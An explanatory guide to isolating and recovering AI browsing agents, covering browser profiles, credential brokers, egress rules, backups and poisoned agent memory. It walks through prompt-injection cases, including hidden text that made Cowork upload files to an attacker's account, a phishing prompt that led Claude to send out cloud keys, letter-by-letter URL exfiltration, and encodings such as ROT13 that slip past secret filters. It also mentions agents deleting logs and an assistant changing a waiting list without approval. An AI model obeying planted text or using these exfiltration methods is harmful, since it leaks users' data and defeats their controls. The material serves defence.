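Since version 136, Chrome has pushed developers toward separate profiles by ignoring requests to open the debugging connection on the default data directory. Thieves had been using that connection to extract cookies. Google's *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* explains that developers must point Chrome to another directory, which uses a different encryption key. A developer who does this won't give the agent the everyday profile by accident, but the change doesn't protect anything the user later logs in to from the new directory.

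Running the agent under a second operating-system account also keeps its browser away from the office manager's documents, as long as she doesn't give that account administrator rights or put her files in a shared folder. It costs nothing, but she has to switch accounts or move files to see the agent's work.

### Whose logins the agent starts with

Commercial products differ in whether the agent starts with the user's existing logins. The browser maker Brave creates a new profile when a user enables its AI browsing feature, and that profile doesn't share cookies, logins or caches with the everyday one. Brave reasons that it's still relatively easy to talk models into risky actions, and that a model can also misunderstand the user. The separation limits the harm in both cases. By May 2026 the feature had reached all of Brave's release channels, but users still had to turn it on through an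 experimental setting.

The agent's profile in Brave starts empty, but according to Brave's help page, the profile and its data persist after the window closes. If the office manager logs in to a supplier's portal for one task, the agent may still be logged in during the next, so she needs to clear the profile's data or delete the profile.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, once had a simpler switch. In its Atlas browser, users could run the agent in a logged-out mode, in which OpenAI says it used no existing cookies and was not logged in to any site. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, and moved the agent into ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex. Users now choose between three browsers:

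- The desktop app has a built-in browser, which keeps its own cookies and doesn't use the Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.
- The cloud browser runs on a remote computer and keeps its own cookies and logins there.
- The Codex extension works in the user's own Chrome profile, with its open tabs and existing logins.

OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* advises developers to use the built-in browser first for public pages that don't require a login. That is sound advice, but when a site asks for a login, ChatGPT may suggest switching to Chrome if the extension can use an existing session there. Once the user accepts, the agent has access to their everyday profile. The extension's permissions can include reading and changing data on all websites, and the remaining limits within that profile are mostly OpenAI's own confirmations and site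 lists.

Anthropic's Claude extension likewise acts on sites where the user is already signed in, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends considering a different profile, without access to banking, healthcare, government or other sensitive accounts. It also strongly advises against using the extension with work accounts that hold sensitive company data, which on a strict reading would rule out the office manager's mailbox.

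Part of Anthropic's concern is that private data can be exposed without any attacker, because Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in and whatever is visible becomes part of the conversation. In Trail of Bits' terms, private data has then moved from a browsing origin through the chat context to a third party's servers. *The Codex Chrome Extension* (Vaughan, 2026) makes the same point about pages that Codex reads, and advises companies to give the agent a dedicated Chrome profile and keep its access to browsing history switched off.

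### Handing the sign-in to the user

Logged-out agents can't do everything people want, so vendors have looked for ways to let an agent into an account without showing it the password. OpenAI's cloud browser illustrates the change. At launch it could not sign in to websites at all, as the July 2026 edition of its help page explained. In August OpenAI added a sign-in form. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes how it works:

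1. The agent reaches a login page and pauses.
2. A separate model checks the request, and where the password would go, for signs of phishing.
3. The user inspects the address and a preview of the form, then types the password and any security code.
4. The form sends them directly to the remote browser, so the agent's model doesn't see the username or password.
5. The agent continues in the logged-in session.

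Gemini also hands control of its remote browser to the user at sign-in. Google says its password manager can instead fill in a saved password on sites the user has approved, without exposing it to the chat or the models. This option is available on the web and Android in the United States. Anthropic offers a similar option through the password manager 1Password.

These methods protect the password, which matters because a stolen password works until the owner changes it and may open other accounts where she has reused it. Some sites also ask for the password before they accept a new delivery address or payee, so a hijacked agent that never had it would be unable to make those changes. However, the documentation for Playwright, a widely used browser automation tool, describes its own feature for hiding secrets from a model as "a convenience, not a security boundary".

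Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that after the agent signs in, the cookie left in the cloud browser is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor. OpenAI keeps the login for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. An agent that signed in to an accounting service on Monday could therefore still have access on Thursday, when it reads a hostile page during an unrelated job.

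Few people remember to clear cookies after every task, so the default matters. Playwright's isolated mode starts each session without any saved state. Amazon Web Services' *Using browser profiles* explains how companies that run their own agents can instead save cookies from one remote session and load them into the next, so that the agent stays logged in. An owner who chooses saved logins should at least keep a separate profile for each job. Clearing a saved login removes only the remote browser's copy, so if the login is stolen, the owner must also revoke the session at the website.

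### Dedicated accounts and the cost of each login

A separate profile determines which accounts the agent can use, and the rights each website has given those accounts determine what it can do in them. A dedicated account is one that only the agent uses, with no more rights than its job requires. The office manager might open a buyer's account at a supplier that can request quotations but has no saved payment card, or give the agent's account read-only access to one folder. A person usually has to set up these accounts. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* forbids Claude from creating accounts, and Gemini hands sign-up pages to the user.

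A dedicated account also lets the office manager see what the agent did on a website and close its account without stopping her own work. If they shared a login, the website's records would mix the agent's actions with hers, and cutting off the agent would log her out too.

Every login still adds an account that a hijacked agent can misuse. If the site displays other people's messages or reviews, the login also adds a place where an attacker can plant text. When an agent is logged in to *k* such sites, text planted on any one of them could direct the agent to any of the others, which gives *k*(*k* − 1) routes between accounts. Three logins give 6 routes, and six give 30. Splitting the six logins evenly between two unconnected profiles reduces the total to 12.

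This count doesn't reflect that some accounts are more dangerous than others. An email account is usually the most dangerous login to add, because other websites send their password-reset links there. Travis Media's post recommends keeping the agent's profile away from the user's password-recovery email and bank. Logging the agent in to that mailbox could expose more than logging it in to a dozen shops.

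The office manager at the packaging manufacturer can do most of the comparison without logging in to anything. She creates a new profile without synchronisation, installs only the agent's extension and sends the agent to the four suppliers' public sites. When the agent reads the hidden line on the third site, it can't open the company mailbox because nobody has signed in to the mailbox from that profile. But the new profile doesn't protect last year's contracts if the agent has a file tool that can reach their folder. In that case, she must withdraw that access or run the agent under another operating-system user or in a virtual machine.

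For a single comparison, she can save the quotations that arrived by email as files and put copies in the agent's workspace, so the agent doesn't need an email login. If she compares prices every week, a dedicated mailbox may be worth setting up. She would forward only quotations to it and would not use it as the recovery address for any other account. If the mail provider allows it, she would also let the agent read messages but not send them.

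The hidden line could still cause harm. It might lead the agent to enter a false price in the table, so the office manager should check the winning offer herself before she orders. It could also get the agent to open a login link that signs its profile in to an account the attacker controls, as in Trail of Bits' test. If the profile persists, the agent might upload next month's specifications there. OpenAI advises checking which account is active before letting the agent continue, but this helps only if the office manager notices the wrong name on the screen.

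The dedicated mailbox also has a weakness that no browser profile can fix. It holds all four suppliers' prices, and the third supplier can send mail to it too. Instructions hidden in a quotation could tell the agent to pass on the other suppliers' offers, much as the Instagram message did with the victim's contacts. The agent needs to read those offers to do its job, so whether they leak depends on where it can send data.

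## Data that leaves through permitted connections

Egress control means rules on where data may go, enforced by software outside the model. Usually the owner writes an allowlist of sites that programs in the sandbox may contact, and a network filter blocks the rest. In two cases that Anthropic described in 2026, an agent sent private data out over a connection open to it, and neither attacker had to break out of a sandbox.

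### The Cowork leak

Cowork's VM blocks most network traffic but allows requests to Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor published a way to steal files through this connection. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a victim who connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files, then uploads a document found on an online forum and disguised as a skill. The document contains instructions in one-point white text.

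When the victim asked Cowork to analyse the files with the skill, the hidden text told the agent to upload the largest file it could find to Anthropic's file-storage service, and supplied an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. The network filter let the request through because the destination was an approved address. The file, which included financial figures and partial social security numbers, arrived in the attacker's account. Cowork never asked the victim to approve anything.

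PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for this demonstration. In a second test, it got Opus 4.5 to send out customer records by the same route, although that model was known to resist injections better. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in claude.ai, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

Anthropic eventually fixed this with a proxy inside the VM that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests carrying the token issued to that VM, so requests using a key planted by an attacker are rejected. Anthropic put the proxy there because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, the proxy runs in the same VM as the code it restricts, so an attacker with full control of the VM might be able to bypass it.

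Anthropic now considers each domain on its allowlist permission for the agent to use every function reachable there, whereas it had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. For example, allowing Anthropic's address so that Cowork could reach the model also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

The same thing could happen with the office manager's dedicated mailbox. She might allow the mail provider's domain so that the agent can read quotations. An attacker could then hide text in a quotation, giving the agent the login for the attacker's own mailbox at the same provider and instructions to save the other suppliers' offers there. Making the office manager's mailbox read-only wouldn't help, because the agent would be writing to the attacker's.

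A permitted domain may also redirect requests to another domain. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) lists open redirects, hijacked subdomains and compromised legitimate sites as ways past an allowlist. A tighter allowlist entry would also specify the account and operation, but a filter can check these only if it decrypts the traffic.

### The phishing exercise

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested the company's own defences by emailing an employee a request for help that included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep access keys, encode its contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the keys 24 times.

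All 25 runs used one prompt, so the figure doesn't measure how often phishing works in general. But the reason for the failure applies more widely. Anthropic's model-level defences look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the user had typed the instructions. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

This was a direct injection, unlike the hidden text on the supplier's page, but a network rule works the same way wherever the instruction comes from. Anthropic names two controls that would have stopped the theft: blocking the outgoing request and keeping the key file out of the agent's reach. The optional Claude Code sandbox provides only the first by default.

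Attackers can exploit the same weakness with planted text that makes a theft look like part of the task. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave models a fake secret and a policy against sending it anywhere except one trusted host. GPT-4o, an older model, ignored ten plainly worded kinds of injection, but it leaked the secret in all 20 runs when the page described it as a checksum to append to the summary. The leak rate ranged from 0% to 100% across five paraphrases, but an attacker who tried three of them would have succeeded about 96% of the time. Newer models may resist these wordings, and the test agent took only one step, so these rates don't apply to current products.

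After the exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Keeping secrets outside the guest

An agent can't leak a password or access key that never enters its environment. One way to keep it out is a credential broker, a program on the host that holds the credential. The agent asks for an operation such as "list invoices", and the broker adds the credential, sends the request and returns the result.

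In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar recommends this for an organisation's most valuable credentials but points out a weakness. If the agent writes the request and the broker only adds the key, a hijacked agent can address the request to the attacker's server, and the broker will send the key there. The broker therefore has to make sure it sends each credential only to its proper destination.

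In a stricter version, the broker writes the whole request. The agent chooses from a fixed set of operations and fills in a few values, but it can't change the address or the login method. McKerchar calls these sealed tools and suggests building them for the three to five most sensitive services. Someone has to define every operation in advance, and the agent can't make requests outside that set. McKerchar found no single project that supplies the full arrangement.

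The other way is to give the guest a weaker credential than the user's, such as the limited token that Cowork's VM gets for each session. An attacker who steals the token can use it only within its limits, and the owner can revoke it without affecting the user's login. If the employee's key file had held such a token, the thief could have done less with it and would have had less time to use it.

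Neither method protects documents that the agent has to read. PromptArmor's attack used the attacker's own credential, so it didn't need any of the victim's. A hijacked agent can also misuse an operation without seeing the key that authorizes it, for example by asking the broker for every invoice.

### Browsing without a short allowlist

An allowlist works well when the owner knows every destination in advance. Lan and colleagues put a secret in the prompt of an agent built on a small model and had the agent summarise a hostile page. Without defences, the agent sent the secret out in all 30 runs. A warning in the system prompt reduced this to 20 runs, and an allowlist that excluded the attacker's domain reduced it to zero.

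An agent that compares suppliers on the open web can't have such a list, and even visiting a page sends data. A browser sends the full address it opens, which can include extra text after the site's name. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a page that contains instructions for an agent to open the attacker's address with a private value attached. The attacker then reads the value in the server's log. Loading an image or typing the value into a search box or form can have the same effect.

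Some agents leak data just by replying. Chat applications such as Telegram and Slack fetch a preview of any link in a message. According to PromptArmor, a hijacked agent can put private data in a link, and fetching the preview sends the data out before anyone clicks.

The user may not notice that an agent is leaking data. In the main experiment by Lan and colleagues, the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95% of the successful attacks its reply to the user looked harmless. The conditions favoured the attacker, but the results show why checking an agent's answers is a poor way to detect theft.

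Scanning outgoing traffic for secrets catches careless attempts. Rahman and Kim built a filter that looked for the secret in plain text, and the model got past it by writing the secret backwards. They then extended the filter to undo reversal and several common encodings. Secrets encoded in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code they had left out, still got through every time. Lan and colleagues showed that an agent can also split a secret into four-character fragments and send them in separate requests. Their own filter for random-looking strings examined only values longer than ten characters, so it wouldn't have checked these fragments.

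### Rules on which addresses an agent may open

A rule can restrict where the agent may go instead of checking what a request contains. Google does this in Gemini with what it calls deterministic outbound link rules. Ordinary code outside the model limits which addresses Gemini may open and which outside services it may pass information to. The code applies the same limits however persuasive the hidden text is. Google added these rules because no detector catches every injection.

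Google doesn't publish the rules in detail, but its Chrome browser gives an idea of how they might work. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which the agent may open an address written by the model only if that address is known and public. The design also divides websites into those the agent may only read and those where it may click and type. A component that never sees page content decides which sites are relevant to the task. In the supplier example, the agent might be allowed to read all four sites but type on none. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and type.

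OpenAI applies a similar test to addresses that ChatGPT opens automatically. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records addresses it finds on the public web. If the exact address is in that record, it probably doesn't contain a user's secret. If it isn't, ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning. OpenAI decided against relying on a list of reputable sites, partly because such sites can redirect elsewhere and partly because a list would cause frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

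The test can still block legitimate work. If a supplier's price calculator puts the quantity and box size in the address, the resulting page may never have appeared publicly. The office manager would get a warning and have to decide whether the numbers in the address were harmless.

An attacker can also extract data using only public addresses, by setting up one page for each letter and digit and having the agent visit them in the order that spells out the data. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security research blog, describes OpenAI's rule as a significant improvement but says this attack remains possible. A choice among *N* pages conveys log₂ *N* bits, so each visit conveys about 5 bits with 36 pages and 10 bits with 1,024. A 16-digit card number holds about 53 bits, so sending it would in principle take six visits with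 the larger set. The post suggests preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would make the attack harder, but an attacker with enough pages could use a new set for each character.

An attack of this kind led Anthropic to restrict Claude's web-fetching tool. The tool could open addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, which prevented the model from composing an address that contained a secret. But it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI security, reports that Ayush Paul built a site that told Claude to identify its user by clicking through the alphabet one letter at a time. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. This blocked the attack but made browsing less useful,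 because many pages are easiest to find by following links.

An address rule restricts only the tools whose traffic passes through it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch bypass its network controls. Even if the owner restricts the VM to three sites, the agent may still be able to read the whole web. The owner has to check each tool separately to find gaps like this.

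### Reading from a saved copy

An agent with "read-only" browsing can't submit forms or upload files, but it can still send data out in the address it requests each time it opens a live page. Reading stored copies avoids this because the request never reaches the website.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's browsing to cached pages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, this keeps live requests from leaving OpenAI's controlled network. Hidden text in a cached page can still mislead the model. The setting has serious drawbacks for the supplier comparison, because prices may be out of date, some pages may be missing, and agent mode is disabled. It also doesn't change network access in Codex, and in company workspaces, connected apps that administrators enable can still send data.

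The network rules leave different routes open:

| Route out | Allowlist of sites | Only addresses already public | Cached pages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private text in an address on the attacker's site | Blocked | Blocked, or left to the user | Blocked |
| A series of public pages, one per letter | Blocked | Open | Blocked |
| A form or upload on a permitted site | Open | Not covered by the rule | Blocked |

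### A research agent with nothing private

The owner can avoid much of this trouble by giving web research to an agent that holds no private data. Rahman and Kim tested a version of this in which a planner held the secret but never saw the page, which a separate reader summarised without access to the secret. The reworded attacks succeeded in 21% of runs against the same model without the split and in none with it. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that this follows from the design, since the reader can't leak what it doesn't have. The system still produced a usable summary in nine of ten ordinary runs, but they expect the split to reduce usefulness more in tasks where the plan depends on what the page says.

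This is one way to follow the "Rule of Two", which keeps any one agent from combining private data, untrusted content and outside actions. The task itself can still reveal sensitive information. If the office manager asks for prices on 40,000 boxes for a product launch in May, a hostile page can collect those details. She should leave out anything a competitor would find useful.

The research agent's results also remain untrusted. Anthropic warns against trusting a helper agent's output more than the raw page it came from, because an injection could pass through the helper and reach an agent with more access. A table that accepts only a supplier's name, a price and a delivery date leaves less room for instructions than a free-form report.

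### What logs can recover

Network logs can help stop a theft only if someone acts on an alert in time. McKerchar suggests that companies first record normal agent traffic, then add alerts for large uploads and for connections to newly registered domains. The alerts might catch an agent sending out a whole folder, but a password is too small to trigger an upload alert.

A theft may also look normal in a log. Anthropic notes that once a hijacked agent has sent data out, the record shows only a successful, authorised call. In the Cowork case, a log of destinations would have listed an upload to Anthropic. To recognise the theft, an investigator would also have needed to know whose key the request used.

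Logs still help after a compromise because they can narrow down what left and when. If the office manager finds that the agent sent out a session token, she can revoke it. If it sent last year's contract, she can tell the supplier and change her negotiating position, but rebuilding the VM or restoring a backup won't undo the disclosure of the prices.

She therefore has to limit this loss before the agent starts. For the packaging comparison, she can give the browsing agent a blank table and have a second agent without web access read copies of the quotations. The second agent needs a connection to its language model, and that connection should accept only that agent's session token. If a quotation contains terms whose publication would seriously harm the company, she should read it herself.

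## Planning the recovery: revoke, rebuild, restore

The owner can't retrieve a contract that an attacker has already copied, but she can still end the attacker's control, find out what the agent did and get the agent working again. How long this takes depends mostly on choices she made before the attack, such as where the agent ran, which accounts it used and what copies she kept.

### Why isolation makes recovery easier

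Suppose the agent ran on the office manager's everyday laptop and started the fake "price calculator". Before she could trust the laptop again, she would have to make sure nothing harmful was left on it. A virus scan finds known malware, but the attacker could have added a browser extension, edited a startup script or changed a setting, and none of these has to look like malware. She could wipe the laptop, but then she would have to reinstall her programs and decide which of several thousand documents were safe to copy back.

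If the agent ran in a VM, she can delete the VM without checking whether it is clean and create a new one from a base image, a saved disk that holds the operating system and the agent's software but none of its work. She can trust the image because she made it before the agent read anything on the web and kept it where the agent couldn't change it. Outside the VM, the attacker could have altered only the shared folder and the few accounts the agent used, so she has little to check and few credentials to replace.

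The list grows if the attack spread beyond the VM. If she opened a spreadsheet that the agent had left in the shared folder, she has to treat her laptop as suspect too. In the worst intrusions, an organisation may have to replace its hardware, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST. A small manufacturer is unlikely to face an attacker that capable. Isolation can also delay the start of recovery, because a company's monitoring software may not detect an attack inside the VM.

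### Microsoft's five rules for OpenClaw

In February 2026 Microsoft published a minimum set of rules for organisations that want to try OpenClaw, although it thinks most may be better off not running the software.

1. Run the agent only in a dedicated VM or on a separate computer that nobody uses for daily work, and treat that environment as disposable.
2. Give it its own credentials and only non-sensitive data, and replace the credentials regularly.
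3. Review its saved instructions for unexpected standing rules, newly trusted sources and changes in behaviour between runs.
4. Back up its state so that a rebuild is quick.
5. Treat rebuilding as an expected control. Reinstall regularly, and rebuild immediately if the agent behaves oddly.

The fifth rule departs most from ordinary practice. Most people reinstall a computer as a last resort, once they are sure something is wrong. Microsoft advises acting sooner because an attacker may persist through a subtle configuration change, which could take a long time to prove. If a rebuild takes twenty minutes, the owner loses only that much time to a false alarm, so it is reasonable to act on suspicion.

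Regular rebuilding also limits how long an attacker's program can survive unnoticed. With a weekly rebuild, code inside the VM lasts seven days at most. A stolen token can last much longer, so the owner should replace the agent's credentials at the same time. She should also keep the logs outside the VM, or each rebuild will erase the evidence of any undetected compromise.

The fourth rule involves choosing how much of .openclaw, the folder where OpenClaw keeps its data, to back up. Backing up only the workspace folder inside it saves the agent's working state without its credentials. A full backup also includes the tokens, which makes restoring simpler but exposes them to anyone who obtains the backup. Microsoft cautions that a full backup may be inappropriate if the owner suspects that someone has stolen the credentials.

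The full backup saves time mainly after an accident such as a disk failure. After an attack, it loses most of its advantage because the owner should already have revoked the tokens in it. The workspace backup is the better choice for most owners. It contains no credentials, so they can keep old copies for longer with less risk.

### The recovery procedure

Official guidance offers principles for this work but no sequence of steps specific to agents. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries advise organisations to develop and test procedures for recovering from a compromised agent. They also want a way to return the agent to known-good behaviour. NIST covers computer incidents of every kind, and its general order is to contain the attack, remove the attacker's footholds and then restore normal operation.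 Applied to an agent, this gives eight steps:

1. Stop the agent and switch off its scheduled runs. If it kept running, it could sign in again after the owner had closed its sessions.
2. Save the logs and a copy of the VM, because rebuilding destroys whatever is still inside.
3. Revoke the agent's sessions and tokens from a clean device.
4. Check its accounts for anything the attacker added, such as access for outside applications, mail-forwarding rules and scheduled tasks.
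5. Fix the cause if possible, then rebuild from the base image.
6. Restore only data that a person has reviewed.
7. Reconcile external effects by comparing the logs with the orders, messages and payments that actually went out.
8. Resume with fewer rights than before.

NIST's 2016 recovery guide recommends writing such a playbook before an incident and protecting it like other security plans, since it may contain sensitive information. The office manager should keep her playbook and the list of the agent's accounts outside the agent's workspace, such as on a printed page.

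#### Stopping, copying and revoking

Suspending a VM is better than shutting it down, because shutting it down loses the contents of its working memory, which may include the attacker's running program. The copy of the VM is evidence even if nobody expects a prosecution, and NIST recommends protecting it from alteration and recording where it came from.

The logs are useful only if the agent couldn't edit them. The six agencies recommend isolating agents in environments where they have no write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. In one of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

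Whether to copy the VM's disk or revoke access first depends on how urgent the theft is. Copying might take ten minutes, during which a stolen token still works from any machine. If the office manager can see somebody using one, she should revoke it at once. Otherwise a short delay may be worthwhile, because closing an account can erase its record of recent sign-ins. NIST describes a trade-off between recovering quickly and investigating thoroughly. Some organisations let an attacker continue in a monitored sandbox to learn more, but NIST warns that the delay can be dangerous and that they should consult their lawyers first. An owner without a security team shouldn't attempt this.

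To revoke access, she should use her phone or another computer that the agent has never used. If she typed a new password on a compromised machine, the attacker's program could record it. Changing the password may not be enough, because many services leave existing sessions open until the user signs out of all devices, and applications that already have access to the account may keep it. Revocation is complete only when the service refuses the old token. The six agencies point out a similar weakness in agent software that checks permissions only at startup, which lets an attacker keep using an outdated approval.

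#### Changes that survive a rebuild

A mail-forwarding rule runs on the mail provider's servers, so it could keep sending the attacker every new quotation after the VM is deleted. Deleting the VM also doesn't revoke an OAuth consent, which lets an outside application use an account without its password. The office manager should also look for unfamiliar recovery addresses, devices and access keys in each account.

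She does this before connecting the new VM to anything, but after closing the open sessions, so that the attacker can't add new rules while she removes the old ones. In NIST's example from ordinary networks, an organisation restores its user directory, but the attacker keeps access through an account that can manage it. For the office manager, the equivalent would be a newly built agent reading a mailbox that the attacker still controls.

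Companies that run several agents have more to check during recovery. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents have come to trust its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and approves payments under the agent's identity. Rebuilding the procurement agent would leave its false output with the agents that relied on it, so the company also has to trace where that output went. NIST warns that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on systems nobody examined.

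#### Rebuilding and resuming

NIST advises organisations to fix the root cause before they put a restored system back into use. Part of the cause here is that the model followed planted text, and the office manager can't fix that. She can block the third supplier's site, since the new agent might otherwise read the same hidden line, and ask the supplier for its prices by telephone. She can also remove the access that made the hijack harmful.

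Rebuilding the VM from its base image restores the agent's local tools but not its remote ones. Anthropic points out that an owner can inspect a locally installed tool and pin its version, while a remote tool can change at any time after the owner approves it. The rebuilt agent may therefore connect to remote tools that have changed since they were approved. Anthropic recommends running unfamiliar remote tools on fake data first, and the office manager could test her whole rebuilt agent that way, with an invented order and four invented quotations.

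External effects need a separate check because a rebuild doesn't reverse them. Some can't be undone even when no attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites a news report of an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not undo the change. If private data left the system, the owner may also have to tell the people affected, depending on the law and her contracts.

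A restored agent should start with less access than it had before. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access in phases and reducing it after failures. The office manager might let the new agent read public pages for two weeks before she reconnects the quotation mailbox. If she finds no unexplained sign-ins, rules or notes in that time, she can declare the recovery over. Setting this test in advance makes it harder for busy staff to declare success too early.

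### Restoring notes can restore the attack

The agent's notes and instruction files are the hardest part of a backup to restore safely. An infected program does nothing until something runs it, whereas text planted in these files can influence the agent when it reads them as part of its normal work. Anthropic lists several places where planted text can persist, including saved memory, project instruction files, shared workspaces and the stored state of scheduled agents. Even if the office manager rebuilds the VM perfectly, copying back a note that describes the third supplier as pre-approved would restore the attack.

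An attacker doesn't need direct access to the memory to do this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to memory and later recalled them on other websites, where they got past permission checks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory and finds that research has concentrated on storing and retrieving that memory more than on recovering it. For now, owners must do much of the reviewing themselves.

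Poisoned notes are hard to recognise, partly because many agents periodically merge old notes into shorter ones. A note that "the supplier's website claims to be pre-approved" can become "the supplier is pre-approved", which no longer shows that the claim came from an untrusted source. Shah and Kathrotia call this authority collapse and cite a study that found it in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with how much authority it carried stopped the resulting unauthorised actions. Deleting the original note may also leave the claim intact in the merged one.

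Labels showing where a note came from help only if the attacker can't write them. In a test that Shah and Kathrotia describe, one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The software around the model should therefore record each note's source, since the model may just repeat a false source written on the page.

The office manager should read the notes in a plain text editor before restoring them. Asking the agent to find the bad ones would put the planted text back into its prompt. A separate model with no tools could check the notes first, but it could miss something. She can restore prices and delivery dates as a table after checking a few against the quotations. If she wrote the instruction files herself and kept the originals elsewhere, she can discard the agent's copies. She should also discard any other note that contains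 instructions for the agent, unless she remembers giving them.

Testing the restored agent on a few ordinary jobs won't prove that its memory is clean. Shah and Kathrotia cite attacks on shared memory in which the poisoned entries took effect only when a user's request contained a particular phrase, without reducing accuracy on other requests. The office manager could compare suppliers successfully all week, then set off the attack the first time she asked the agent to place an order.

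### The cost on a laptop and in a VM

The numbers in this example are invented. The agent has run the fake price calculator and saved a false note. In one case it was working on the office manager's everyday laptop, in her usual browser profile, and in the other in a VM with a dedicated mailbox, one supplier account and a token for the model. The office manager allows six minutes to revoke each credential and twelve minutes to check each account for changes.

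| Task | Everyday laptop | Agent VM |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the system for investigation | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| Revoke credentials | 60 credentials, 6 hours | 3 credentials, 18 minutes |
| Check important accounts for changes | 15 accounts, 3 hours | 2 accounts, 24 minutes |
| Rebuild | 5 hours | 20 minutes |
| Review data before restoring it | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| **Total** | **20 hours** | **2 hours 12 minutes** |

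During the 20 hours she also has no laptop for her other work, while in the second case only the price comparison stops.

Work on accounts makes up nearly half of the laptop total, and using separate accounts saves this time whether or not the agent runs in a VM. If she had logged the VM's browser in to 30 websites, revoking those logins alone would take three hours. The table also leaves out external effects, such as an unwanted order for 40,000 boxes, which would take the same time to cancel whichever machine the agent used.

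For the VM, the largest remaining task is reviewing data, so keeping fewer notes would shorten the recovery much more than a faster rebuild. If the agent saved only a table of prices, the review might take ten minutes instead of an hour.

### How far back the backups go

A backup is safe from an attack only if it predates the attack. Suppose the office manager copies the agent's workspace every night and keeps each copy for 14 days. The third supplier's page plants the false note during the day on 1 June. She discovers it on the morning of either 10 June, nine days later, or 21 June, 20 days later.

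| | Noticed after 9 days | Noticed after 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Copies she still has | Nights of 27 May to 9 June | Nights of 7 to 20 June |
| Copies from before the attack | 5 | 0 |
| Newest clean copy | 31 May | None |
| Notes she must review or lose | Those since 1 June | All of them |

With *k* daily copies and a delay of *d* days, she has *k* − *d* clean copies, or none if the delay is *k* days or more. Keeping one copy from the end of each month for a year would help in the second case, because she would still have the one from 31 May. Notes are small text files, so storing the twelve extra copies costs almost nothing. Copying the workspace every hour instead wouldn't help if she still deleted copies after 14 days.

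After 20 days without a clean copy, she can still rebuild the VM, since the base image is older than any backup and doesn't expire. The agent starts with an empty memory, and she re-enters what it needs from her own records. This is a nuisance if the agent was comparing prices, but an agent that has managed a complicated project for months could lose most of what made it useful.

The example assumes she knows that the attack began on 1 June, but she may only know when she first noticed something strange. If she saw an odd order on 5 June and restored the copy from the night before, she would bring the false note back. Logs can help her find the true date, but Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which existing agent logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded the time. In a separate benchmark of failures involving several agents, the best of three early methods found the step responsible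 in only 14.2% of cases. The failures were mostly ordinary mistakes, and a clever attacker might be harder to trace.

Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the record of any session that contributed to a memory for as long as the memory exists. If the office manager deletes logs after 30 days but keeps notes for a year, she will eventually have notes whose origin she can't check.

The agent should have no way to reach the backups. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) deals with attackers who use AI, but its advice also suits recovery from a hijacked agent. It recommends backups that are recent, tested, and protected from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. A backup folder inside the shared workspace does not have this protection, because a hijacked agent could edit every copy in it. Even a protected copy can hold a poisoned note,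 so NIST recommends checking backups for signs of compromise before using them.

### Disposable and persistent environments

An owner can avoid many of these problems by giving the agent a new environment for each job. Anything an attacker leaves inside disappears when the job ends, and the agent has no notes from earlier jobs that could be poisoned. This works well for a one-off price comparison. The agent starts with a blank table, reads four websites and returns the completed table, and then the VM is deleted.

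A disposable environment is inconvenient for work that continues from day to day, because the agent loses what it learned and the user has to supply files and logins again each time. If she automates this by copying the same saved notes and browser cookies into every new VM, she also brings back most of the risk. The attacker's program would be gone, but a poisoned note or an old login would return with each job.

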